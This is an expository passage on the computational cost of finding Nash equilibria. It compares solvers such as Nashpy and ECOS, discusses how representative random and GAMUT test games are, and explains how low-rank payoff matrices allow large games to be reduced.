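Running time also matters for small games if a program has to solve many of them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes algorithms that solve a zero-sum game at each step of training. On random 6 by 6 games, Nashpy took about 0.75 seconds per game to list all equilibria and could not handle some degenerate games. The algorithms instead use the convex optimization solver ECOS, which is fast and solved every random game in the tests. Solving the games still takes a considerable part of the computation.

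### How typical the test games are

Uniformly random games are a poor guide to games with conflicting interests, such as Blotto games, because random games usually have equilibria with small supports. GAMUT is more varied but has a similar bias. In the 2025 multiplayer tests, the spatial branch-and-bound method found a pure equilibrium or a close approximation within two seconds for every game. Only one type of game consistently produced nontrivial equilibria.

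Some games are also easier than random ones. Li and colleagues found that approximation algorithms made smaller errors on GAMUT games than on random games. Tables derived from game trees have a structure that the sequence form can use.

Another shortcut is available when payoffs depend on only a few quantities. Suppose the row player's payoff matrix A has rank 2, so that A = MN, where M is an m by 2 matrix and N is a 2 by n matrix. If the column player uses strategy y, the payoffs of the rows are M(Ny), which depend on y only through the two numbers in Ny. The rank of A is different from the rank of a game discussed earlier, which is the rank of A + B.

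*Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) uses the low rank of the payoff matrices to replace a large game with a reduced one. In tests on ten random 500 by 500 games with two rank-2 payoff matrices, finding all equilibria of a reduced game took about 10 seconds on a desktop computer. For a general 500 by 500 game, just listing the vertices of one polytope could take longer than the age of the universe.
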